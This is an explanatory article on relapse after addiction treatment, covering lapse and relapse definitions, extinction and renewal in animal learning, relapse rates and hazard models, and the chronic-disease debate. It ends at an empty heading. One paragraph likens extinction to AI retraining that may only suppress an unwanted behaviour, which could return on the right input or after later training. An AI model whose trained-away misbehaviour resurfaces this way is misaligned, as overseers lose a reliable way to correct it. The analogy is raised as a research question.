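# Relapse after addiction treatment: cues, stress, old settings, and what they suggest about retrained AI models

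## What lapse, relapse, cue and extinction mean

Many people who stop using alcohol, nicotine, heroin or another drug later start again, often within weeks or months of treatment. Clinicians call a return to regular or dependent use a relapse. Researchers have traced relapse to stress, contact with things the person associates with the drug, and the places where the person used it. Much of the explanation comes from the psychology of learning, and some of the field's main terms, including extinction, come from conditioning experiments on animals.

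### Diagnosis and treatment

Clinicians commonly diagnose addiction with DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In DSM-5 the condition is called substance use disorder, and each type of drug has its own diagnosis, such as alcohol use disorder or opioid use disorder. A person has the disorder if they have met at least two of eleven criteria within the past 12 months.

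*What Is Recovery?* (2020) sorts the criteria into four groups. Three criteria are bodily or close to it: tolerance (needing more of the drug for the same effect), withdrawal symptoms, and craving (a strong desire for the drug). Two concern loss of control, which means taking more than intended or failing to cut down. Two more concern the drug crowding out the rest of life, as when the person spends a great deal of time on it or gives up other activities for it. The last four are harms and risks: neglected duties, trouble with other people, physical or psychological problems, and use in dangerous situations.

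Two or three criteria make a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one. The word "addiction" often refers to the severe end of this scale, according to *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders*. Tolerance and withdrawal do not count towards the diagnosis when a patient takes a drug such as an opioid painkiller under medical supervision, because the body normally adapts to it. Older studies usually use the term "dependence", a diagnosis in the manual's previous edition that required three of seven criteria.

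Addiction treatment takes several forms. Detoxification is supervised withdrawal from the drug. In residential care, the patient lives at the treatment centre for a time. Patients can have individual or group talking therapy there or in outpatient clinics. Medication includes naltrexone and acamprosate for alcohol, and methadone and buprenorphine for opioids. Many patients receive more than one of these treatments, and many also attend mutual-help groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous.

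### Lapse, relapse, abstinence and remission

Abstinence means not using the drug at all. A lapse is a single episode of use after a period of abstinence, while a relapse is a return to regular or dependent use. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* (Brown, 2025) separates the two by duration, describing a lapse as temporary and a relapse as prolonged. *Neurobiology of Stress-Induced Nicotine Relapse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats a more precise rule for smoking, which counts at least one puff a day for seven days in a row as a relapse and an isolated episode as a lapse.

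A lapse can lead to a relapse. Brown cites an imaginary case from the learning theorist Mark Bouton, in which a former smoker walks into a bar and lights a cigarette. The bar has other reminders of smoking, such as the taste of alcohol, and these prompt more smoking until the lapse becomes a relapse. For this reason, *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* (2011) treats relapse as a process that unfolds over time, with no single defining moment.

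DSM-5 defines remission by symptoms. A person is in early remission after at least three months without meeting any criterion except craving, and in sustained remission after twelve months. Craving can last long after the other symptoms have gone. A person who still drinks can also be in remission. *Variety in alcohol use disorder relapse definitions* (Sliedrecht, Roozen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a drink or two does not end a remission unless the drinking brings back physical or social problems. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, is stricter and requires abstinence for full remission. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism's definition of recovery falls between the two, allowing some drinking but no heavy drinking and no symptoms other than craving.

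Researchers often lack the data to apply any symptom-based rule. *Examining alcohol use disorder recovery definitions and demographic reporting in studies* (2026) covers 20 studies of how the brain recovers after heavy drinking. All 20 teams assessed symptoms at the start, but none repeated the diagnostic interview later, so nobody can tell how long their participants had been in remission.

Neither manual defines relapse, and researchers have filled the gap in different ways. Suppose a man leaves treatment for alcohol use disorder without drinking. In week 3 he has a single drink. He then abstains again until week 9, when he begins to drink every day. In the terms above he lapsed in week 3 and relapsed in week 9, but three published definitions give three different results:

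- In *Psychological and Clinical Parameters as Predictors of Relapse in Alcohol-Dependent Patients* (2025), the researchers counted any use as relapse, whatever the amount. By that rule he relapsed in week 3.
- In *Effects of depressive symptoms and peripheral DAT methylation on neural reactivity* (2015), relapse meant drinking on at least three days in a row, and a shorter lapse that the patient ended without further harm still counted as abstinence. By that rule he relapsed in week 9.
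- In *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (2026), the researchers looked back over the past 14 days and counted a man as relapsed if he had taken five or more standard drinks (four or more for a woman). By that rule the answer depends on the date of the interview. In week 8 he has not relapsed, and in week 12 he has.

DSM-5 requires three months without symptoms for early remission. He has gone only eight weeks, so he is not yet in remission when he starts drinking daily.

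Definitions vary throughout the literature. Sliedrecht and colleagues reviewed 321 papers on alcohol relapse from 2000 to 2019 and found 101 different definitions, 74 of relapse and 27 of remission or recovery. They found no definition in 70 papers. Only twelve papers stated how long a person must have abstained before renewed drinking could count as relapse, which matters because someone who never really stopped cannot relapse.

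Definitions of relapse also vary for other drugs. *Substance Use Disorder Treatment Outcomes* (Narváez-Camargo, Lozano-Rojas and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 studies of relapse in patients treated for various substance use disorders. In nine, any reported use counted as relapse. The other 13 used different rules, and in two of these a return to treatment was the sign of relapse. A few research teams distinguished a lapse from a relapse. In one heroin study, occasional use was a "slip", while relapse meant daily use, three positive urine tests in a row or withdrawal symptoms.

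The choice of definition matters more for some groups of patients than for others. Biernacka, Coombes and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic contributions to alcohol use disorder treatment outcomes*, pooled data on 1,083 people from three alcohol medication studies and applied two definitions of relapse to the same three months. 59% relapsed if any drinking counted, and 52% if relapse required at least one heavy drinking day, meaning five or more drinks for a man or four or more for a woman. The gap is small because most patients who drank at all also had at least one heavy day. Since a single heavy day was enough, even the lower figure includes people who lapsed and then stopped. A definition that required regular drinking could give a much lower number.

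Researchers must also decide how to count patients they lose contact with. In the Echo trial, researchers counted them all as relapsed, reasoning that people who relapse tend to avoid researchers out of shame. Biernacka and colleagues instead counted such patients as abstinent up to their last contact and made no assumption about what came after. The first method guards against overstating a treatment's success, but it also records some abstinent people as relapsed. Choices like these shift the whole relapse curve, which plots how many treated people remain abstinent over time.

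Sliedrecht and colleagues would drop the word "relapse" and measure outcomes by degree, for instance by how many symptoms a patient still has and how well the patient functions in daily life. They argue mainly that under a yes-or-no measure, a patient who has cut down from daily heavy drinking to an occasional beer counts as a failure. This is a fair objection to the "any use" rule, but a weaker one to a definition that reserves relapse for regular or dependent use.

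### Two kinds of learning

In Pavlovian learning, a person or animal learns that one thing predicts another. Wang and colleagues describe the standard test with nicotine. Researchers inject a rat with nicotine and confine it to one side of a box. At other times they inject it with salt water and confine it to the other side. After several rounds they let the rat move freely, and it spends more time on the nicotine side. That side has become a drug cue, even though the rat did nothing to earn the drug. A drug cue is any sight, smell, object or feeling that a person or animal has repeatedly experienced along with the drug. For a smoker, it might be a lighter or the smell of tobacco.

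In operant learning, an animal learns that an action brings a result. For example, a rat presses a lever and receives a dose of nicotine, so it presses again. Researchers call this self-administration. Human drug use involves both kinds of learning at once. A drinker learns that the smell of a bar predicts alcohol and that ordering a drink produces it.

### Extinction adds new learning

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its reward or expected outcome no longer follows. Researchers extinguish the preference for one side of the box by repeatedly putting the rat there without nicotine, until it no longer favours that side. They extinguish lever pressing by delivering salt water instead of nicotine when the rat presses, and it presses less and less.

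The evidence suggests that extinction leaves most of the rat's original learning in place. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments, most of them on rats and mice, and describes extinction as new learning that competes with the old. The animal learns that the drug no longer comes, and this new memory suppresses the response. But the new memory is tied to the setting where the animal formed it.

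Two observations support this account. An extinguished response often returns when the animal leaves the setting where extinction took place, an effect called renewal. Once the drug is available again, animals also usually resume taking it faster than they first learned to take it. If extinction had erased the original memory, a change of setting would not bring the response back, and the animal would have to learn it from the beginning. In one alcohol experiment that Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe, rats that had gone through extinction were slower at the start of the session when alcohol became available again, but over the whole session they responded about as much as rats with no extinction training.

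Rats that have learned to work for sugar also show renewal, so the persistence of old learning seems to be a general feature of how animals learn, not specific to drugs. The return of a behaviour shows that some of the old memory survived extinction, but not that all of it did. The old memory may also change. In some nicotine experiments, extinction weakened the later return of drug seeking only if it took place shortly after a reminder of the drug.

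A patient can abstain without undergoing extinction. Someone who spends two months in a residential clinic, away from the old bar and the old friends, has had no chance to learn that the bar and the friends no longer lead to the drug.

People who retrain AI models have become interested in the record of relapse after addiction treatment because they face a similar question about whether further training has removed an unwanted behaviour or only suppressed it under the conditions of that training. A suppressed behaviour might return in response to the right input or after some later training.

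### Triggers and vulnerabilities

A trigger is an event that can prompt a return to drug use at a particular moment. The research deals mainly with three kinds: drug cues, stress and settings. In people, stress includes quarrels and the discomfort of withdrawal. In animal experiments, it is usually a mild electric shock to the feet, a period of restraint or a drug that causes anxiety. A setting is the place where drug use occurred, such as a room, a street or, for a rat, a particular cage.

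Cues and settings overlap, since a room is made up of things one can see and smell. Researchers distinguish them because they can vary one without the other. For instance, they can return a rat to the cage where it took heroin but leave out the light or tone that accompanied each dose. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that the cage alone is enough to revive heroin seeking.

A vulnerability is an ongoing condition that makes a trigger more likely to lead to drug use. Chronic pain, loneliness and poor sleep can be examples. In *Relapse Prevention*, Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt (1999) make a related distinction between immediate determinants of relapse, such as a risky situation and the person's skill in coping with it, and "covert antecedents", such as a stressful way of life. The two schemes do not match exactly, because poor coping skill is an ongoing condition but counts as an immediate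 determinant, and Larimer and colleagues also include urges and cravings among the covert antecedents.

Kelly, Klein and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Long-term relapse* that cues and the after-effects of withdrawal matter most in the first months, and that slower changes matter more after a year or longer in remission. They interviewed 50 people who had relapsed to alcohol after at least one year in remission (3.6 years on average). The typical participant named four changes in the preceding year that had definitely contributed, and these changes tended to accumulate as the relapse approached. A change in vigilance, meaning how far the person still treated recovery as a daily priority, was common and influential. Physical pain was less common, but those who had it often blamed it for their relapse.

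Kelly and colleagues relied on people's own explanations after they had relapsed, and had no comparison group of people who stayed well. They also did not interview anyone who relapsed early, so the contrast between early and late relapse remains a hypothesis. Still, the interviews make it plausible that a relapse can develop over a long time, even when the events of one evening seem to explain it.

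Stress can be both a trigger and a vulnerability. A year of debt is a vulnerability, and an argument on a Friday night, which may well be about that debt, is a trigger.

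## How many people relapse after treatment, and how soon

Relapse rates after addiction treatment vary so widely between studies that no single figure, including the often-quoted 40–60%, fits them all. This is partly because researchers count relapse differently. The share of patients who have relapsed at least once since treatment can only grow with time, but the share using the drug on a given date can fall because some people who relapse stop again.

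Most of the figures describe people who entered treatment, and they may not hold for everyone with an addiction. Heyman (2013) notes in *Quitting Drugs* that people who stay addicted into old age typically appear in follow-up studies of treated patients. People who quit after a few years without help tend to appear in community studies.

### Opioids and other illegal drugs

Some of the highest relapse rates are among patients who withdraw from heroin or another opioid in a residential unit. Smyth, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Lapse and relapse following inpatient treatment of opiate dependence*, interviewed 109 patients between 18 months and almost four years after they had entered an Irish unit for detoxification. Of these, 99 (91%) had relapsed, which the researchers defined as returning to daily opiate use. Sixty-four of them had relapsed within a week of leaving, when returning to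 opiates carries an increased risk of fatal overdose.

Lyons (2010), in a summary of the study under the same title, reports that 72 patients had lapsed (used an opiate at least once) within a week, and 80% had within a month. So nearly nine in ten of those who lapsed in the first week returned to daily use that same week.

Lapses had less serious consequences in London. Gossop, Green and colleagues (1989), in *Lapse, Relapse and Survival among Opiate Addicts after Treatment*, followed 80 opiate patients for six months after discharge. Within six weeks 71% had used an opiate, but at six months 45% were abstinent and living in the community. Since only 29% had not used an opiate in the first six weeks, at least 16% of the patients must have used one and then stopped again.

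*Inpatient opiate detoxification in Geneva* (2000) followed 73 patients admitted to a small hospital unit and reported occasional use separately from dependence. After one month, 35% were completely abstinent, and the rest were split about equally between occasional use and renewed dependence. After six months, 37% were abstinent, 13% had lapsed occasionally and 50% were physically dependent again. Some of the abstinent patients were in residential treatment, where drugs are harder to get. Excluding them lowers the abstinent share at six months to 28%.

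The measured relapse rate can depend heavily on whether researchers count readmissions or follow patients after discharge. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* cites two counts of patients from the US federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. In one, 64% of 17,741 people admitted between 1935 and 1952 had not been readmitted by 1955. In the other, researchers followed 1,881 discharged patients for one to four years and found that 90% had become addicted again. Many people evidently relapsed without going back to the hospital.

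*Tracking Study on the Relapse and Aftercare Effect of Drug Patients*, a more recent study from China, followed 510 people released from compulsory detoxification during the year to September 2017 and counted any renewed drug use as relapse. Of these, 243 (47.6%) used again, about 180 of them in their first week. Relapse was less common among the 153 people who received professional support after release (27%) than among the other 357 (57%).

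Evidence on cocaine and amphetamines is more limited. *Relapses in Illicit Drug Use Among Probationers* covers people on probation in Bavaria, who were not a treatment sample. After three years the cumulative relapse rate was 24.2% for cannabis, 15.2% for opiates, 5.2% for amphetamines and 2.1% for cocaine. The researchers calculated each rate for the whole cohort, so the low figure for cocaine may only mean that few of these people had used it. The rates therefore don't show which drugs are hardest to give up.

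### Alcohol

Zywiak, Kenna and Westerberg (2011), in *Beyond the Ubiquitous Relapse Curve*, analysed a year of drinking records from 550 patients in US treatment programmes. They divided the year into thirteen 28-day months and classified each patient in each month as abstinent, drinking lightly or moderately, drinking heavily, or drinking very heavily. Very heavy drinking meant days with at least ten drinks for a man or eight for a woman.

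A relapse curve based on the first drink doesn't show how patients later move between abstinence and different levels of drinking. Only 26% of the patients were abstinent in all thirteen months, but 57% were abstinent in the last month for which the researchers had data, while 28% were drinking very heavily. These two states were the most stable. Depending on the month, an abstinent patient had a 79–89% chance of being abstinent the next month, and a very heavy drinker had a 70–78% chance of drinking very heavily the next month. Light or moderate drinkers stayed in that state only 36% of the time, and most often became abstinent next.

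Many patients drink before treatment ends. Senn, Volken and colleagues (2022), in *What is the relapse risk during treatment?*, followed 103 inpatients at a Swiss clinic for 42 days, using breath tests, urine tests and self-reports. The patients could leave the clinic at weekends, and any drinking counted as relapse. About a third of them (33 patients) relapsed. Senn and colleagues also cite an earlier Swiss follow-up in which about 40% of former inpatients reported being abstinent after one year.

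*Examining circadian rhythm dysregulation using actigraphy among treatment-seeking individuals*, a 2026 cohort study, counted any drinking as relapse and found that 26 of 103 people (25%) relapsed during the outpatient phase. Half of those 26 had relapsed by day 11, and the last did so on day 28. Biernacka and colleagues found that 59% relapsed under the same definition, but over a longer period, three months.

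### Smoking

Among smokers who try to quit without treatment, most relapse occurs in the first eight days, according to a review by Hughes and colleagues (2004), *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers*. They found eight usable relapse curves, from two studies of people quitting alone and five untreated control groups. Across a wider set of studies, 3–5% of smokers achieved prolonged abstinence for six to twelve months after a given attempt.

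That figure is for one attempt, and many smokers try repeatedly, so the share who eventually quit can be much higher. It also doesn't show that nicotine is harder to give up than heroin, because the opioid patients had received treatment and most of the opioid studies measured something other than unbroken abstinence.

### The shape of the relapse curve

A relapse curve shows the percentage of a group who have not used the drug again, so it starts at 100% and drops as people relapse. Hunt, Barnett and Branch (1971), in *Relapse rates in addiction programs*, found that the curves for heroin, alcohol and smoking were strikingly similar, all falling steeply at first and then flattening. The similarity suggested that a common process might underlie relapse to very different drugs.

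The curve flattens somewhat even if the risk of relapse stays constant, because fewer people are left to relapse. If 20% of those still abstinent relapse every week, a group of 100 loses 20 people in the first week, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third. To find out whether the risk itself is falling, researchers look at the hazard, the chance that someone still abstinent at the start of a period will relapse during it. In this example, the hazard is 20% every week.

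In real groups the hazard usually falls. Kirshenbaum, Olsen and Bickel (2009), in *A quantitative review of the ubiquitous relapse curve*, compared several mathematical functions on data from 20 alcohol and tobacco treatment studies. The best fit was the log-logistic function, which gives the share still abstinent at time t as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/a)^b)

Here a is the time by which half the group has relapsed, and b sets the shape. The hazard falls from the start if b is 1 or less, and rises before falling if b is greater than 1. For example, if a = 4 weeks and b = 1, half the group is still abstinent at week 4, a quarter at week 12 and a tenth at week 36. The hazard drops from 0.25 per week at the start to 0.025 at week 36.

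Kirshenbaum and colleagues concluded that relapse curves share the same basic shape, and suggested that this shape may depend on how long a person has already been abstinent. Hughes and colleagues, however, found that eight curves for untreated smokers differed from one another, even after they adjusted the curves to end at a similar level. Eight curves are not many, but the disagreement counts against a universal law of relapse.

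*Modelling continuous abstinence rates over time from clinical trials of pharmacological interventions* also looks for a single function. A power function best described abstinence over time for smokers given a placebo, nicotine replacement or the drug bupropion, and a logarithmic function did for those given the drug varenicline. The researchers inferred from this that one relapse process operates both during and after treatment. However, they had data only at 12, 26 and 52 weeks. Many different processes could produce a smooth line through three points, and most smokers who relapse do so before week 12.

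### Models in which each person's risk falls

The most direct explanation for a falling hazard is that abstinence gets easier. *Dynamic effects of smoking cessation on disease incidence* builds this into an equation for former smokers, with the hazard at s months after quitting given by

hazard(s) = A × k × e^(−ks)

The number k sets how fast the risk declines. The hazard adds up to A over a lifetime, and the share of people who never relapse is e^(−A). If A is 1.6, for instance, about 20% of quitters never smoke again.

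Another approach is a Markov model, which divides people into a few states and gives each possible move between them a probability that depends only on the person's current state. *Longitudinal transitions in initiation, cessation, and relapse of cigarette smoking* explains that standard versions therefore ignore how long the person has been in that state. A model with one abstinent state would give somebody who quit yesterday the same relapse risk as somebody who quit last year. Modellers can avoid this by letting the relapse rate decline with time or by adding a second abstinent state.

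Peter Killeen proposed a three-state Markov model of smoking cessation in 2011. A basic model with three states can work as follows. Everyone who quits starts in a vulnerable form of abstinence. From there a person either relapses, at rate r, or moves into secure abstinence, at rate c. Nobody leaves the smoking state or the secure state. The share still in vulnerable abstinence at time t is e^(−(r+c)t), and the share abstinent in either form is

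S(t) = c/(r+c) + r/(r+c) × e^(−(r+c)t)

With r = 0.30 and c = 0.05 per week, 35% of the group is still abstinent after four weeks and 16% after twelve, and the curve levels off at 14%. The group's hazard falls because secure people make up a growing share of those still abstinent.

Smokers often quit again after a relapse. Luo, Crainiceanu and colleagues allow for this in *Analysis of Smoking Cessation Patterns Using a Stochastic Mixed-Effects Model* by using three states: smoking, transient quitting and permanent quitting. Researchers can't directly observe whether a person has quit transiently or permanently, because a smoker who has stopped for good looks the same as one who will start again after the study ends.

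### The same curve without any change in risk

*Interpreting relapse curves* (1979) raised a basic objection to reading such curves as evidence that abstinence gets easier. Because of selection, a group's hazard can fall even if nobody's own risk does. People with a high risk relapse early and drop out of the count, so those who remain are increasingly people whose risk was low all along.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have a constant 30% chance of relapsing each week, and the other 400 have a constant 1% chance. In the first week the group's hazard is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1% = 18.4%. Each week the number of high-risk patients still abstinent falls by 30%, and the number of low-risk patients still abstinent falls by 1%.

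| Start of week | High-risk patients still abstinent | Low-risk patients still abstinent | Group hazard for that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 144 | 384 | 8.9% |
| 9 | 35 | 369 | 3.5% |
| 13 | 8 | 355 | 1.7% |

By week 13 the group's hazard is less than a tenth of what it was, and the relapse curve has the familiar steep start and long tail. But the eight high-risk patients who are left each still have a 30% chance of relapsing that week, so a clinician would be wrong to tell them that the worst is over.

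A better-fitting equation does not solve the problem. The three-state formula above produces exactly the same curve as a group in which 14% of people would never have relapsed and the other 86% relapse at a constant rate of 0.35 per week. The log-logistic function is ambiguous in the same way. When b = 1, it also describes a group whose members each have a constant hazard, if those hazards are exponentially distributed, with many low values and a few high ones. The good fit that Kirshenbaum and colleagues found is therefore compatible with their suggestion about time spent abstinent, but does little to support it over selection.

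Patients differ in their risk of relapse. In the Irish study, patients whose discharge was unplanned relapsed at 2.6 times the rate of those who left as planned. Among Senn and colleagues' inpatients, each additional DSM-5 criterion for alcohol use disorder raised the hazard of a first relapse by 44%. At that rate, a patient who meets nine criteria has about three times the hazard of a patient who meets six, and both counts were common in the clinic.

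Brain responses may also separate patients by risk. In *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes*, researchers used brain scans to score 39 alcohol patients on a pattern of activity linked to craving. Patients with lower scores had about a third the relapse hazard of those with higher scores, although the effect weakened when the researchers adjusted for reported craving. With differences this large, some of the fall in the group's hazard must occur because higher-risk patients relapse first. It is unclear whether individual risk also falls, and by how much.

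### Data that could separate selection from real change

A record of when each person first relapsed cannot show whether abstinence itself lowers the risk of relapse, because it contains only one event per person. Repeated attempts by the same people are more useful. Imagine a smoker who, in each week of an attempt, has a 30% chance of relapsing if she hasn't already. About 30% of her attempts that last until week 5 will fail in that week, the same share that fail in week 1. If abstinence protects her, attempts that reach week 5 should fail less often in that week than attempts do in week 1. Comparing her with herself removes the differences between people, though her attempts may still differ from one another, for example in how determined she was.

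Luo and colleagues had data of roughly this kind, on 29,133 smokers observed every four months, and their model estimates each smoker's individual probabilities of moving between states. Researchers can use such data to check whether risk changes between the first year and the third. But because so many attempts fail within days, observations four months apart provide little information about the first week, when the curve is steepest.

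*Long-Run Abstinence After Narcotics Abuse* uses the drug and treatment histories of more than 800 people who had received methadone treatment. Its model separates the probability that a person ever relapses from the timing of the relapse, and lets both vary between individuals. The researchers found that short-term success did not automatically lead to long-term abstinence. A model like this can estimate how much people differ, but when the data include only one relapse per person, the estimate depends heavily on how the modellers assume the risk of relapse changes over time.

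Senn and colleagues recorded repeated relapses over a much shorter period. Among people who had not yet relapsed, the daily risk of relapse fell from about 1.1% on day 7 to 0.6% on day 42. Adjusting for age, sex, years of addiction and number of DSM-5 criteria barely changed the decline, so those differences do not explain it, though unmeasured ones might. The estimate for day 42 is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 1.1%.

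Among patients who had already relapsed once, the hazard of another relapse stayed stable. Drinking may cancel whatever protection abstinence had built up. It is equally possible that the patients who relapsed once were the high-risk ones, whose hazard would not have fallen anyway.

A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could assign patients to a shorter or longer stay in a drug-free setting and measure the hazard of relapse from the day each patient leaves. Random assignment would give both groups a similar mix of high-risk and low-risk people, so a lower hazard after the longer stay would be evidence of change within individuals. The researchers would have to count everyone they assigned, including those who left early, or the groups would no longer be comparable. They would also have to give both groups the same amount of therapy to isolate the effect of time.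 The Irish patients who completed the full six-week programme did relapse later than those who left early, but they were not randomly assigned to stay and may have had a lower risk from the beginning.

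## Whether addiction is a chronic disease like hypertension or asthma

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse defines addiction as "a chronic, relapsing brain disease" (quoted in *Addiction and Moralization*). The definition combines the idea that addiction usually lasts or comes back with the idea that it is a disease of the brain. Either could be true without the other. Pneumonia, for example, is a disease but is not usually chronic.

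Relapse after treatment is the main evidence for calling addiction chronic. In *Drug Dependence, a Chronic Medical Illness*, McLellan, Lewis and colleagues (2000) used relapse to argue that doctors should treat addiction as they treat type 2 diabetes, hypertension and asthma. They chose these illnesses because each has effective treatments but no cure.

### The comparison with diabetes, hypertension and asthma

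McLellan and colleagues argue that genes contribute to addiction about as much as they do to chronic illnesses such as hypertension and asthma, that patients with any of these illnesses often fail to follow their treatment, and that they relapse at similar rates. They conclude that insurers, doctors and researchers should apply the same standards to all of them. They also argue that choices about salt, weight and exercise affect who develops hypertension, in reply to the objection that people bring addiction on themselves by choosing to take drugs.

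The table gives their figures. Heritability, measured from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in risk within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

| Condition | Heritability | Patients who fully follow their medication schedule | Relapse or recurrence within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.30–0.55 | under 60% | 30–50% |
| Type 2 diabetes | about 0.80 | no figure | no figure |
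| Hypertension | 0.25–0.50 | under 40% | 50–70% |
| Asthma | 0.36–0.70 | under 40% | 50–70% |
| Addiction | 0.34 (heroin, men) to 0.61 (cigarettes) | no figure | 40–60% |

McLellan and colleagues' comparison is less complete than their conclusion suggests. They meant to compare addiction with type 2 diabetes, but their adherence and relapse figures are for type 1, a different illness. They also give no adherence percentage for addiction, although they report that many patients drop out of treatment or ignore advice to continue it. They have better evidence that poverty, lack of family support and psychiatric illness predict poor adherence and relapse in all these conditions.

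The overlapping heritability figures don't show that addiction is a disease. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, points out that identical twins also resemble each other more than non-identical twins do in their religious and political beliefs. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, accept that most behavioural traits are partly heritable, but reply that genes can contribute to a disease even though they also shape healthy behaviour. That is right, but it shows only that heritability is compatible with the disease view.

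### Where the 40–60% figure comes from

McLellan and colleagues state that 40–60% of patients treated for alcohol or drug dependence return to active use within a year of discharge. They draw this range from a long-term study of treated alcoholism, a one-year follow-up of patients in a large US study of drug treatment, and a book chapter that McLellan co-wrote. The range summarises follow-ups of mixed groups of patients, and some groups, such as the Irish opiate patients, nearly all of whom relapsed, fall well outside it.

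Later in their paper, 40–60% is the share of patients who are continuously abstinent a year after discharge. The other 40–60% have used at least once, so the earlier relapse figure of 40–60% counts lapses as relapses. The paper adds that 15–30% of patients have used but have not resumed dependent use, which leaves between 10% and 45% who have returned to dependent use.

For the other illnesses, McLellan and colleagues count patients as relapsed if their symptoms return badly enough to need additional medical care. A single high blood pressure reading therefore doesn't count as a relapse, although a single glass of wine does after addiction treatment. The nearest equivalent measure for addiction is a return to treatment. Scott, Dennis and White (2004), in *Recovery Management Checkups*, cite US figures of 25–35% of patients readmitted within a year and 50% within two to five years. But readmission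 rates miss people who relapse and don't return to treatment, as the records from the Lexington hospital showed.

The evidence for the medical figures is also weak. Four of the six works that McLellan and colleagues cite for them have titles about compliance with treatment, not recurrence. Because the definitions differ so much, the similar percentages in the last column are partly a coincidence. McLellan and colleagues acknowledge that even marked similarities would not prove that addiction is a chronic illness.

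### Judging a treatment after it stops

McLellan and colleagues make a stronger argument about how researchers evaluate treatment. They imagine a 28-day programme for hypertension in which patients receive counselling about diet and exercise but few receive medication. Researchers follow up 6 to 12 months after discharge and count patients as successes only if their blood pressure has stayed normal throughout. Most treatments for hypertension would fail this test. Doctors infer that a drug was working if blood pressure rises after a patient stops taking it, but many people infer that a clinic failed if a patient drinks after leaving.

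This is a good reason to judge methadone or buprenorphine by what happens while patients take it. It is a weaker reason to judge a short residential programme this way, because the programme aims to change how patients live after they leave. If most of them soon return to dependent use, the programme has not achieved that aim, whether or not the condition is chronic. Relapse after discharge also does not by itself show that a treatment worked. Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether patients did better during treatment than they would have without it.

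Some short interventions have effects that outlast the sessions. McLellan and colleagues describe a trial in 15 cities with 4,000 people who injected drugs and had come for an HIV test. Researchers randomly assigned them to the test alone or the test plus three counselling sessions. Six months later, 20% of those who received counselling were injecting, compared with 45% of the others. Six months is a short follow-up, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that addiction treatment works only while it continues.

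### Remission in the general population

Heyman argues that addiction looks chronic mainly because researchers have studied people in treatment, who are not typical of people with addictions. He used four US surveys of the general population, which included people who had never sought treatment. Among those who had ever met the criteria for a drug disorder, he calculated the share who had not met them in the past year. It was 57% in the survey of the early 1980s, which counted people as remitted only if they had no symptoms, and 76%, 83% and 81% in the three later surveys, which allowed up to two symptoms. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports a similar figure of 72% for people with a history of cannabis dependence in a Canadian survey.

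One of the US surveys, with about 43,000 participants, also recorded when symptoms began and ended. Heyman used these data to estimate half-lives, meaning the time by which half of those who became dependent had remitted. The half-life was about 4 years for cocaine, 6 for cannabis, 16 for alcohol and 30 for cigarettes. He found that a simple exponential equation fitted the data closely:

R(Y) = A × (1 − e^(−rY))

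R(Y) is the share of people in remission Y years after they became dependent, A is the share who eventually remit, and r sets how fast they remit. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, which gives 48% in remission after 4 years and 80% after 10. For alcohol, A is 0.95 and r is 0.05, which gives 52% after 16 years. Under this model the chance of remitting hardly changes with time, so someone dependent for ten years is about as likely to remit in the next year as someone dependent for one.

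These figures do not contradict high relapse rates after treatment. Researchers measure time to relapse from the end of treatment, but Heyman measures time to remission from the start of dependence. According to Scott and colleagues, most treated people who reach lasting abstinence go through three or four treatment episodes over about eight years. Such a person can be counted as relapsing several times in clinical studies and as remitting once in a survey.

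A person in remission from cocaine dependence may be dependent on alcohol, and some people in remission will relapse after the interview. Heyman checked for relapse using studies that assessed treated patients at least three times, and the share in remission tended to rise from one assessment to the next. It could not have risen if most people in remission soon relapsed and no one else entered remission in their place. Most Vietnam veterans who had been dependent on opiates also stayed in remission for many years.

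Surveys miss some people with addictions, including many in prison. If they missed one person for every four they counted, and none of those missed had remitted, a remission rate of 80% would fall to 64%. Heyman calculates that the surveys would have to miss three people for every one they counted to bring the rate down to 20%, which would mean nearly 20 million more current addicts in the United States.

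### Why clinics see the longest cases

Suppose that 100 people in a town become addicted every year, 50 of them for two years and 50 for twenty. Once the numbers stabilize, the town has 100 people with short addictions and 1,000 with long ones. Half of the people who become addicted recover within two years, yet 91% of current cases are long. A clinic that drew its patients at random from current cases would see mostly long addictions, and its staff could easily conclude that hardly anyone recovers quickly.

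Clinic patients are not a random sample of people with addictions. In the survey Heyman used to estimate the half-lives of addictions, at most 16% of currently dependent people were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. People in treatment also have more psychiatric disorders than other people with addictions. The bias was stronger in early research, much of which followed men from American prison hospitals, many with long arrest records and little steady work. Heyman compares these samples to the far end of the remission curve, which represents the few people who have not yet remitted.

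This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of Heyman's conclusions. Because one equation fits the data so well, he infers that people with addictions do not divide into voluntary users who quit and compulsive users who relapse. But if everyone had the same constant chance of remitting, patients in clinics would be as likely to remit as anyone else, however long they had been addicted. Clinic samples can mislead about future remission only if some people are more likely to remit than others.

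Heyman's data show that remission rates differ between groups. For cocaine, r is about 0.21 for white Americans and 0.09 for Black Americans. Other researchers found that marital status and high-school completion accounted for racial differences in remission. In an equal mix of two groups with these rates, the combined rate would fall only from 0.15 to about 0.12 over ten years, as the faster group remitted. That decline would be hard to detect because few people stay dependent on cocaine for so long. The good fit is evidence against a sharp split between people who quit quickly and people who never quit, but it doesn't rule out moderate differences.

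### The reply from defenders of the disease view

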